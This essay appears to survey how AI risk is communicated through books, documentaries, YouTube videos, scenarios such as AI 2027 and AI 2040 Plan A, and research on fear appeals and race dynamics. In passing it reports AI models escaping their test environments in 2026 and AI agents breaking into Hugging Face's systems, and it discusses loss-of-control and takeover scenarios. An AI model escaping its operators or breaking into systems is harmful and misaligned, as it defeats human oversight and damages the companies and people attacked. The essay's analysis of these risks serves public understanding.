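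Some of these authors regard Yudkowsky as part of the problem. Cory Doctorow's 2026 book on AI treats hype and doom as parts of the same sales pitch, and ICWA's *Who serves whom?* cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a prime example of a warning that flatters the product. The criticism has some force when readers absorb only the claim that AI is "powerful enough to end the world", which can appeal to investors. It fits the book itself less well, since the book asks governments to shut the business down. Adam Becker is just as hostile, but his *Atlantic* review of the book describes its authors as earnest and "just wrong", not as grifters. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reports that Becker's own book, *More Everything Forever*, opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for immortality and abundance, which makes him a character in a story about Silicon Valley's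 dreams.

*The AI Con* has aged less well than the others in one respect. Bender and Hanna's advice to laugh at inflated claims was useful against products that didn't work, but the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were evidently capable. Hao's and Lepore's arguments don't depend on AI being weak, and those incidents arguably strengthen them, since companies built the models and set up the tests.

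Robert Wright goes to the opposite extreme from Hao in *The God Test* (2026). According to The New Republic, he presents AI as an outcome of evolution, perhaps the final one. At that scale, readers can take in billions of years but can't see the part that any executive, official or voter plays.

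## Documentaries and online video

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) follows Daniel Roher, a worried father-to-be who wants to know what AI will do to his first child's life. Roher, who won an Oscar for his documentary *Navalny*, directed the film with Charlie Tyrell. "Apocaloptimist" combines "apocalypse" and "optimist".

### A father-to-be asks the experts

*A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) divides Roher's interviews into roughly four groups. First he talks to pessimists, who convince him that people face misery or even extinction. His wife says she needs him to find hope, so he talks to optimists. He then looks for people who can help him find a way between the two extremes, and apparently concludes that the heads of the AI companies hold all the power. Finally, he talks to some of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. He also interviews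 Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Bengio and Hao, among others.

Roher and his viewers don't need to know anything about AI to ask his question. When an expert uses an unfamiliar term, Roher has a natural reason to ask what it means. The baby also makes the danger feel closer, since a disaster in 2045 would happen to the child Roher is expecting. Viewers who identify with him move from fear to hope and then to something in between, which is probably easier to sit through than 104 minutes of warnings.

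But the plot depends on Roher's feelings. He leaves the pessimists because his wife needs hope, and the optimists may never have to answer what the pessimists said. Whether to be afraid is also a different question from whether training can give a machine the wrong goals, and on screen, experts can seem to settle the first question with a steady voice and a kind face. Viewers in a cinema also can't go back and check a step in an argument that they doubt, as readers can.

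A father's question is mostly about his own family and the future, so it gives him little reason to ask who is already being harmed or what a treaty should contain. And if chief executives really hold all the power, other viewers can do little after the film except worry.

### Cinemas, Netflix and a membership drive

The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. According to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026), it took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in two weeks. At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 people over the two weeks, and about 23 a day in each cinema on the opening weekend. Few documentaries do much better. *Melania*, about the president's wife, opened to about $7 million in early 2026, which Fortune (2026) called the best opening for a documentary in 14 years, excluding concert films.

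Viewers could rent or buy the film at home after only 18 days, and it reached Netflix by mid-September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That is the number of people with access, and far fewer may have watched it. An Australian complained under the announcement that she couldn't find anywhere to watch it.

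The Center for Humane Technology is an American nonprofit whose co-founders appear in the film, including Tristan Harris, who describes AI development as an arms race. It asked its readers to host screenings and share the film with five people, hoping to create "massive public pressure". On its page about the film, viewers can download a discussion guide and a report on the changes the centre wants, or join a campaign called the Human Movement.

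The campaign's seven principles include that companies should have to test products before releasing them, governments should agree on international limits, and AI shouldn't imitate humans or replace meaningful work. The others cover liability, personal data and the balance of power in society. Its allies include children's advocates, Buddhists, a national security think tank and the Center for AI Safety. A campaign this broad gives almost anyone a reason to join, including people who don't believe in superintelligence, but members who joined because they worry about chatbots or jobs may not care much about a treaty. The campaign gives viewers a way to take part, which Roher's interviews with chief executives do not. The number of viewers who join would be a better measure of the film's effect than its ticket sales.

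### Hype from both camps

Most critics liked the film, and Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive, but Emily Bender, whom Roher had interviewed, did not like it. She says she agreed to the interview because she thought he wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience. She and the journalist Decca Muldowney call the result "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". In *The AI Con*, Bender had already accused both pessimists and optimists of hype, and she and Muldowney think Roher lets himself be swayed by each in turn.

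Muldowney and Bender give two examples of claims that Roher doesn't challenge. One speaker says that AI can create images "from scratch", although image generators depend on enormous collections of existing pictures. Another moves from the patterns in language to the claim that AI can "uncover the patterns of the entire universe and everything in it". Muldowney and Bender also complain that Roher treats quite different products as one thing called AI, and mixes them up with machines that don't exist yet.

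The complaint about fact-checking seems right. A frightened beginner is well suited to asking the questions but not to checking the answers, and a viewer who trusts Roher may take his silence for agreement. The order of the interviews also suggests that the truth lies somewhere between the pessimists and the optimists. That leaves out people like Bender, who think both sides are wrong about how powerful AI will become. But the two sides may agree that AI will be powerful because they are right about that.

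Roher's public comments indirectly defend *The AI Doc* (2026). "I'm really scared," he told Democracy Now! in October, adding that he was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. The Center for Humane Technology likewise presents the film as his journey, with a wide range of experts, through questions that many people ask. This is a fair defence of a memoir, but it doesn't answer Muldowney and Bender, who object less to his fear than to his failure to investigate whether the people who caused it were right.

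### A history instead of a journey

Muldowney and Bender much prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the same festival a day earlier. Bender appears in it too. Like Roher, its director, Valerie Veatch, began her film after an image-making tool shocked her. Roher told Altman that playing with an image generator had terrified and impressed him. Veatch was one of a group of artists testing OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Its racist and sexist output horrified her, as did the company's lack of interest when the artists pointed this out.

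Veatch responded by reading and following footnotes. She interviewed about three dozen experts in different fields and found archival footage of John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. She then traced the history back to the eugenicists of the 19th and early 20th centuries who helped found modern statistics, on which machine learning depends. The film also covers environmental damage and the poor treatment of workers.

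Viewers of Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* can learn that people chose the name AI for reasons that included money and prestige, and that its makers could have decided differently. Roher's film presents the same companies as a fact of life that a new father has to cope with. But the history can't show whether a future system will escape its operators, just as people's opinions of the founders of statistics don't affect whether its methods work. One reviewer called Veatch's film already behind the times. Muldowney and Bender reply that the history still matters when companies change their marketing. They are right about the history, but a film that left out what the newest systems can do would still leave an important gap in viewers' understanding.

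*AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, a documentary by Nick Holt, has a third kind of plot. Weitzman (2026), reviewing it for TheWrap, describes a series of scientists and entrepreneurs who dramatically changed their minds about AI, beginning with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now sees warning people as his main mission. A change of mind suits film because viewers can watch someone give up a belief that made him famous. But a story about people who changed their minds leaves out the experts who looked at the same evidence and kept their views.

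### Giving the agents voices

Films about superintelligence have little they can film directly, so they mostly show people talking. Netflix's *AI Gone Wild*, released on 12 October 2026, had a real event to depict. In July, AI agents created by OpenAI researchers had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pozirekides (2026) writes for Netflix in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* that hundreds of agents took about 17,000 actions in two days. The filmmakers drew on METR's investigation of the attack and used AI to generate a voice for each agent.

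The showrunner, Steve Yaccino, said that the agents had disagreed with one another and had used exclamation marks and words of awe and surprise, which his team wanted to capture. The voices make it easier to follow which agent did what, but they also add qualities that the written record can't contain, such as an age, an accent or a tremor. Yaccino's team picked the versions it liked best by trial and error. Ishiguro's readers have to imagine how Klara sounds, but Netflix viewers hear an agent sounding excited and will find it hard to remember that nobody knows whether it felt anything.

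Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave the filmmakers an interview and then criticized the film. Benchmark.pl's *Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa* (2026), a Polish report, says he accused it of distorting the break-in to frighten people. Delangue has a company to protect, so he isn't a neutral judge. But his complaint matters for anyone making such a film, because viewers who learn that one scene exaggerates a real break-in may doubt the rest of the film.

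### *AI 2027* on YouTube

Campaigners were making short films about AI before chatbots became famous. In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, released *Slaughterbots*, made with Stuart Russell. In the film, an executive on stage shows off a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them with a small explosive. Fictional news reports then show swarms of the drones killing politicians and students, and Russell appears at the end to call for a ban. The drones do exactly what people tell them, so viewers learn about misuse but not misalignment. However, the film explains both the danger and a proposed remedy in eight minutes.

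The *AI 2027* scenario is hard to film, but in July 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours turned it into *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the first long video on its channel AI in Context. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) says it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. The presenter, former actor Aric Floyd, tells the story in a carefully lit studio, using board-game pieces to represent the companies and countries.

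According to a transcript by Coconote, Floyd begins with Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster and a clip of Vance saying he had read the scenario. He then reveals the ending, saying "it predicts the extinction of the human race unless we make different choices". Viewers who leave after two minutes have heard the conclusion and some reasons to respect the author, but no argument for it.

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that by late December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing. That is an average of between nine and ten minutes a view, or 29% of the video. If everyone who bought a cinema ticket for *The AI Doc* stayed to the end, they watched for about 184,000 hours in total. The video had over 80 times as many views as the film had ticket sales but,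 on that assumption, only about eight times as many hours of viewing.

It isn't clear how much of this success was due to the video itself. The BBC World Service and another YouTuber also did unusually well with videos about *AI 2027*, so the scenario may attract viewers whoever presents it. The channel's second video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself Hitler, had 2.7 million views, though people watched a larger share of it (35%).

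Some people who already knew the scenario found the video more powerful. Under Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd's launch post, one viewer wrote that watching *AI 2027* had made them more emotional than reading it. But a presenter can't keep stopping to qualify dates, as the written version does in its footnotes. One critic complained that viewers might not realise how far the story depended on its authors' guesses. Another said that the video didn't make an argument. The team seems to have partly agreed. It later wrote that its first two videos had addressed its central message only indirectly, and for the third it adapted the story of Sable to present a full argument for worrying about loss of control.

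### What does a minute of attention cost?

Donors pay for many of these videos and would like to know which are worth the money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by the attention they get for each dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length of video × share watched × audience × fidelity × agreement

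The first three terms give the total minutes watched. The others are weights:

- Audience is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world and higher for people with more influence or useful skills.
- Fidelity measures how well a video gets important ideas across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to cover AI safety.
- Agreement runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants people to hear.

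Abramovitch and Chen divide the result by the cost, including the value of any unpaid work. For example, people watched Michaël Trazzi's short TikTok clips about AI for about 4.15 million minutes over roughly three months. Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000, which gives 160 minutes per dollar. Trazzi set the weights at 3, 0.45 and 0.75, which multiply to about 1, so the adjusted figure is still about 160. Abramovitch's weights multiply to about 0.1, which would make it 16. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the weights, since both figures use the same viewing time and cost.

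Abramovitch acknowledged that his weights were subjective and encouraged readers to substitute their own. Overall, he estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income to watch videos would buy only 10 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment. Even if his estimates are far off, a good video is probably a cheap way to get attention.

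The measurements had problems too. When creators didn't supply data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched a third of each video. Miles replied that they had overestimated his funding and left out his most popular work, understating his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. The comparison also covers only channels that survived long enough to be noticed, whereas a donor who funds ten new channels may pay for nine failures to get one success.

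Mox, a community space in San Francisco, nevertheless used the comparison to propose a fellowship for new video makers, saying that each dollar invested "yields approximately 120 viewer minutes". That figure was an average for existing channels, and beginners could get far fewer minutes per dollar. Chen later co-founded a similar programme, the Frame Fellowship. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the fellowship chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants for its first course in early 2026.

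The formula's most doubtful assumption is that donors should pay for minutes watched. It values the hundredth minute someone spends on the subject as much as the first, although a newcomer probably learns more from the first. It also treats ten million people who watch for a minute and do nothing as equal to a million who watch for ten minutes and write to a politician. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) argues for counting what viewers do. Trazzi also gives extra credit to original stories such as *Writing Doom* (2024), Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about television writers who have to make a superintelligence their next villain. The film cost less than $20,000 and had about 500,000 views. Trazzi suspects that it changes minds more than yet another video about *AI 2027*.

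Trazzi's best example is a video by the YouTuber Siliconversations about how quickly viewers could email their representatives using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A more expensive cartoon, which the channel Rational Animations made with ControlAI, had 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understands it, led to far fewer emails. The Siliconversations video was almost entirely about sending the email, and it may have attracted people who were already willing to send one. Some of them may also have written to more than one politician. Another channel might therefore not get the same rate by adding a request at the end of a video.

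Messinger wrote that the *AI 2027* video team lacked good data on who was watching and whether their behaviour changed. She wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but wasn't sure what to ask them to do.

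## Telling stories about collective action

Messinger's team had a story but didn't know what to ask viewers to do, and this is partly a plot problem. A plot needs people whose choices matter, but in a collective action problem such as the AI race, everyone may choose sensibly and still help cause a disaster none of them wanted.

Suppose a novelist writes about the chief executive of an AI company who lies awake wishing that everyone would stop racing, then orders more chips in the morning. Readers will want to know why she doesn't just stop. Her honest answer, that a rival would carry on without her, sounds like an excuse. Whether it is one depends on people at the rival company, who aren't in the scene. The novelist could make the rival a villain, but then readers would expect the race to end once someone got rid of him.

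### When racing stops paying

Game theory can describe the executive's position without making anyone a villain. Two companies each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's decision. The table shows what one company gets, and its rival faces the same table.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Racing brings a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Because racing brings more whatever the rival does, both companies race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paused.

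Now suppose both companies come to fear that even a lone winner might lose control of what it built. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. A company that thinks its rival will pause with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Pausing has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means when *p* is above 50%.

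Tristan Harris told Democracy Now! in October that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" becomes greater than the fear of losing to a rival. The game partly supports this claim. After the change, two companies that have both paused have no reason to resume racing, but if both are already racing, neither has a reason to stop. If each sees a 40% chance that the other will pause, each expects a payoff of 1.2 from pausing and 1.4 from racing, so both will race even though they fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to each other.

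A single unconvinced company can also keep the race going. If it still believes that racing alone is worth 4, it will race, and its frightened rival then does better by racing too. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a more hopeful game. If any racing leaves everyone with 0, nobody can gain by it, and pausing is better as long as there is some chance that the other company will pause. But this helps only if the people running both companies believe the title.

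Real companies also differ in their incentives. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news about an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI. While writing it, he realised that once one company began to pull away, those a couple of months behind would have a reason to demand safety rules, because they no longer expected to win. A novelist could write about an executive whose moral concern about safety emerges just as her company falls behind.

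### Knowing that the others know

Each company's decision depends on its guess about the other, whose decision depends on a guess about the first. Besides being frightened itself, each has to know that the other is frightened, know that the other knows this, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies and other events people watch together are useful because they create common knowledge. One of his examples is Apple's advertisement for the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. A new kind of computer is a better purchase if many other people buy one, and everyone who saw the advertisement knew that millions of others were seeing it at the same time. If Apple had instead sent each viewer a letter with the same facts about the computer, the recipients would not have known from it that the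 others had received one too.

By this argument, a story about AI could matter even if it changed nobody's opinion. A hundred people who watch *The AI Doc* in one room each learn that ninety-nine others cared enough to come, which they wouldn't learn by streaming it at home. But attendance doesn't show that people believed the film, and if the audience laughs, it becomes common knowledge that nobody is worried.

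Public statements by company leaders have another weakness. In both versions of the game, a company gains if its rival pauses, whatever the company itself plans to do, so even a leader who intends to race has a good reason to call for a pause. Because rivals know this, a company will probably need to see what its rival is doing, as well as hear what it is saying, before its estimate rises above 50%.

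### Giving the race a face

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) tells a story about a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so all of them earn nothing. The owners agree to run filters at $300 a month, and each now earns $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 and everyone else earns $699, so a second owner follows, and eventually the lake is as filthy as before. Steve doesn't have to be especially wicked to do this, because switching off his filter saves him $300 and costs him $1, and every other owner could do the same.

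Alexander calls the force behind such situations Moloch. After the name appeared in the title of an AI paper, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traced it through Alexander's essay to Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and then to the biblical god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. A story can make Moloch its villain without accusing anyone, so readers can hate him and still see why Steve did what he did.

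Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critical essay, describes a Moloch situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for the first game above. Both players can see from the beginning that they will end up worse off, but this doesn't help them. This drier description has an advantage because readers can look at the table and ask which number to change. A fine of $400 a month would have stopped Steve. Readers who picture a demon are less likely to think of a fine, and the poetry may persuade them that the problem is ancient and unbeatable.

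The remedy Alexander offered in 2014 was a superintelligence with human values, which he called a Gardener. This leaves readers of his essay about dangerous races with little to do except hope that the right competitor wins.

### Who gets to choose in *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* puts people back in charge by making the future depend on a committee's 6–4 vote. If one member changed sides, there would be no majority for the race. The two endings show readers that the choice matters. But people outside the committee have little influence, and the 10,000 who march in Washington don't change the outcome.

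The writers Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that *AI 2027* hides the leverage people have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Reboot's podcast episode *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* quotes Huang's view that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the forecasting credentials and the very specific story created an illusion, especially for people who hadn't thought much about AI. Dai and Huang also compared the scenario with *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's 2020 climate novel, in which an international agency slowly persuades central banks to pay people to keep carbon out of the air. Much of the novel's plot consists of people persuading other people, which is mostly missing from *AI 2027*.

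Kokotajlo replied in the jasmi.news interview that the scenario was one branch on a tree of possible futures, and that his team was already working on another branch that would show what people should do. The reply is partly convincing, since the scenario's two endings already allow for choice. But a story that picks the most likely event at every step tends to leave out human intervention. Suppose there are 20 ways people might interrupt the race, such as a new law or a strike, and each has an independent 5% chance of happening. The most likely story contains none of them, yet the chance that at least one happens is about 64%. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) similarly calls the scenario unrealistically smooth, and says that surprises such as firm regulation could slow events more than any breakthrough could speed them up.

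Even admirers of *AI 2027* thought it was missing something. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi recalls a strong criticism that it had two endings but no practical path forward. He compares the happier ending to a desperate last throw in an American football game.

### A plan written as a story

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, published a recommended path in July 2026, after a year's work. They call it Plan A and describe it as what should happen, as opposed to what will. Left alone, the companies in the story would have built superintelligence in 2030. The main steps are:

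1. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The new president proposes a deal to China, which accepts because it has similar fears and is also losing the race.
2. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. They suspend new training in the meantime.
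3. Training resumes in the open. Companies publish their research, though not the finished models, and both countries raise the permitted level of ability at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. These AIs work under heavy guard on the problem of making their successors trustworthy.
5. Around 2040, once people are confident that they have succeeded, governments give AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

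In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains how the authors handled the problem of plot. America is wise "by narrative fiat", while all other countries have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit. This gives the story a protagonist who makes choices and an opponent who isn't a villain. But it also assumes away America's half of the collective action problem, so the story can test only whether the other half can be solved.

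The solution in *AI 2040 Plan A* changes both of the numbers that matter in the two-company game. Inspectors raise each side's estimate that the other is holding back, and an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction reduces the reward for breaking the deal. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its new ones in Mongolia. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the reasoning. If the deal fails, America and Canada will move to seize China's machines, but China will destroy the machines first, and the same will happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Neither side can then race with the chips it accumulated during the truce.

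The authors expect inspections to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. This is one of their reasons for not pausing indefinitely, and another is that treaties end. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and even the START treaties between America and Russia lasted only a few decades.

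The slowdown would still feel fast. In the story, AIs take most jobs, and the government pays everyone a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Readers expecting a story about caution may find this more alarming than the race.

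### Would anyone sign it?

Plan A is unlikely to happen, even by its authors' estimates. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually gave it a 3–15% chance, and that they put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". Even if countries adopted it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," he told Axios, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

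Friedman's main objection is that two countries can share a fear and still have no deal that both would accept. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up. China would want this, but the United States would refuse. China would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. He also thinks the story portrays the United States as a country where a frightened president can order companies about, when Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. He would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections.

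*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critical essay, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with a kind of AI that would learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators are alarmed. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. This makes a good scene, but the essay doubts that either country would sign an agreement whose only remedy when talks fail is to wreck the other's economy.

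Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly accept a better procedure, and thought that muddling through with open research was still better than the present situation. The essay's author argued in a further comment that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Russia and America both have radar that can detect missiles, each knows that the other has it, and each knows that the other knows, so a missile launch would quickly become common knowledge. The equivalent sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree.

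Kokotajlo found it harder to answer the essay's complaint about surveillance. Once most of the economy runs on AI, governments that can inspect the machines could read almost everything. He said Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use, and asked whether any rival plan was safer. He conceded that governments might begin the plan and then drop the privacy protections.

Some objections come from the choice to tell the plan as a story. Zvi reports that Richard Ngo, who helped improve the drafts, found it hard to tell which events the authors were recommending and which they had included for realism. Ngo suggested removing the dates, though Zvi thinks critics would then have mocked the plan for having none. Still, the plan's title illustrates Ngo's concern, since anyone who reads only "AI 2040" could take the date for a deadline. But Alexander says that superintelligence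 arrives soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them.

The most common criticism in Zvi's collection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should make sacrifices to delay it. Improving the treaty wouldn't address that objection. Nate Soares, by contrast, calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. He mainly hopes that trying it would convince leaders to shut down AI development altogether.

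### Fear, and something to do about it

Kokotajlo's advice to listeners, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, is for two groups. People who understand hardware can build inspection devices, and people who work in policy can push for tighter rules at home, which he now thinks America should adopt before inviting China to match them. The advice doesn't include anything for people in other jobs, such as nurses or electricians. Alexander suggests something modest that voters could do tomorrow, which is to ask whether a politician's proposal for AI leads anywhere as good as Plan A.

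Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to frightening messages that don't tell them what to do. In an influential 1992 theory, Kim Witte proposed that people who hear a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and concerns them. If so, they judge whether they can do anything effective about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by changing the subject, denying the threat or dismissing whoever warned them.

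A small planning task can help people act on a warning. In a 1965 experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave students booklets urging them to get a free tetanus injection, some with frightening descriptions and photographs of the disease. The frightening booklets made students more eager to be vaccinated but hardly affected how many went. Adding a campus map and asking students to work out when they could go raised the share who got vaccinated from about 3% to about 28%.

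Later evidence suggests that a warning without advice more often has little effect than does harm. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 127 papers, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 SD on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do, but they found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired. Most of the research deals with health, where the recommended action protects the person who takes it. A tetanus injection works even if nobody else gets one, but one letter to a senator about AI does almost nothing unless many other people write too. A reader's belief that writing will help therefore depends on what she expects strangers to do, just as the executive's decision depends on her rival.

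### Jobs and children instead of extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that campaigners should mostly stop leading with extinction because it triggers people's defences against thoughts of death, depends on exponential growth that few people grasp intuitively, and resembles nothing in anyone's experience. The paper applies the point about exponential growth to *AI 2027*, whose accelerating pace may make it feel unrealistic. It recommends stories about work, relationships and mental health instead.

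In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that a child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures on their lives, and that a campaign should begin with those pressures.

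In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The results fit the paper's recommendations less neatly than its summary suggests. The mental health theme also did poorly, mainly because people disliked one message in this test, a very short first-person story about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. The winning theme has a problem too. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

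The method also forces people to rank messages, so one has to come last. It can't show that talking about extinction does harm, or that anyone who preferred a message about jobs would sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanation. The fieldwork also came before the AI break-ins of 2026, which gave people something more familiar to connect with loss of control.

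Their strategy depends on anger about present harms leading to rules that also guard against greater ones. If parents demand a law after a chatbot contributes to a suicide, that law might require independent testing before any release, which would also help against a dangerous superintelligence. But the strategy's proponents admit that the law might only set age limits for chatbots.

In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued for speaking plainly, because people who sound embarrassed by their own concern teach listeners not to take it seriously. Speaking plainly also helps to keep people's trust. Someone who joins a campaign about jobs and later learns that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction may reasonably feel tricked.

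The two-company game suggests a stronger reason. A company that wins the race while other people lose their jobs still gets its payoff of 4. Stories about unemployment may lead voters to demand a law that punishes racing, but they give the company no reason to hold back. Only a loss that the winner shares can lower that payoff to 2. Campaigners may therefore need stories about work and children to reach voters, and plain talk of extinction to reach the few hundred people who decide whether to race.

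### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a film made for American television by ABC, in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors around Lawrence, Kansas, slowly die of radiation sickness. The characters are doctors, farmers and students who have no part in the decisions that lead to the war. The film never makes clear which side fired first, so viewers have no villain to blame.

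The film also gave viewers nothing to do. A closing caption expressed the hope that nations would find a way to avert such a day. ABC then broadcast a discussion in which the astronomer Carl Sagan and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, among others, disagreed about nuclear policy. By Witte's theory, viewers should have turned away from the subject.

Trippenbach and colleagues count the film among those that succeeded in mobilising the public. They say it succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But surveys taken before and after the broadcast provide only weak evidence of that success. Several research teams, including one led by the political scientist William Adams, generally found that the film got people thinking and talking about nuclear war but changed their opinions on arms policy very little.

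These surveys may understate the effect. Newspapers had discussed the film for weeks, so people questioned just before the broadcast had already absorbed some of its message. Large majorities already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, which left few people to convert. None of the surveys measured whether the film gave viewers a better idea of how many others were afraid, which is the effect implied by Chwe's argument.

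The better evidence concerns one viewer, President Reagan, who saw the film at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed", and that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. So the film affected him, but he saw it as support for a policy he already held as well as a reason to fear war.

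The following January, Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. By then he had also attended a Pentagon briefing on America's nuclear war plans and learned that a NATO exercise in November had alarmed Moscow, so historians can't isolate the film's influence. Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, has denied the popular story that Reagan later sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in his arms agreements.

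Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles in December 1987, four years after the broadcast. Gorbachev was not yet in power when the film was shown. The treaty allowed each country's inspectors to visit the other's missile bases.

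## What experiments on AI stories and messages have found

Researchers testing a message about AI can randomly assign who reads it, whereas Americans chose for themselves whether to watch *The Day After*. Researchers have run several such experiments on AI risk, along with surveys that have no comparison group. Few of these studies test a story.

### One victim or many

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues (2024) wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to show how many people the problem affected. Each of 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read one version of one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

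Concern rose whichever story people read, and it rose more when the story had a single victim. The main coefficient is negative (−0.06) because the researchers coded the single victim as 1 and the statistics as 2, so people who read the statistics were less concerned. A caption in the same post says that readers found the single-victim stories less vivid, which contradicts both the text and the coefficients and is presumably a mistake.

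The difference was small, about 0.1 SD if the two groups were equally large. This estimate comes from converting the p-value of 0.016 to a test statistic of about 2.4 and multiplying it by 2/√1,794. Stories have a similar advantage over exposition in research on other subjects.

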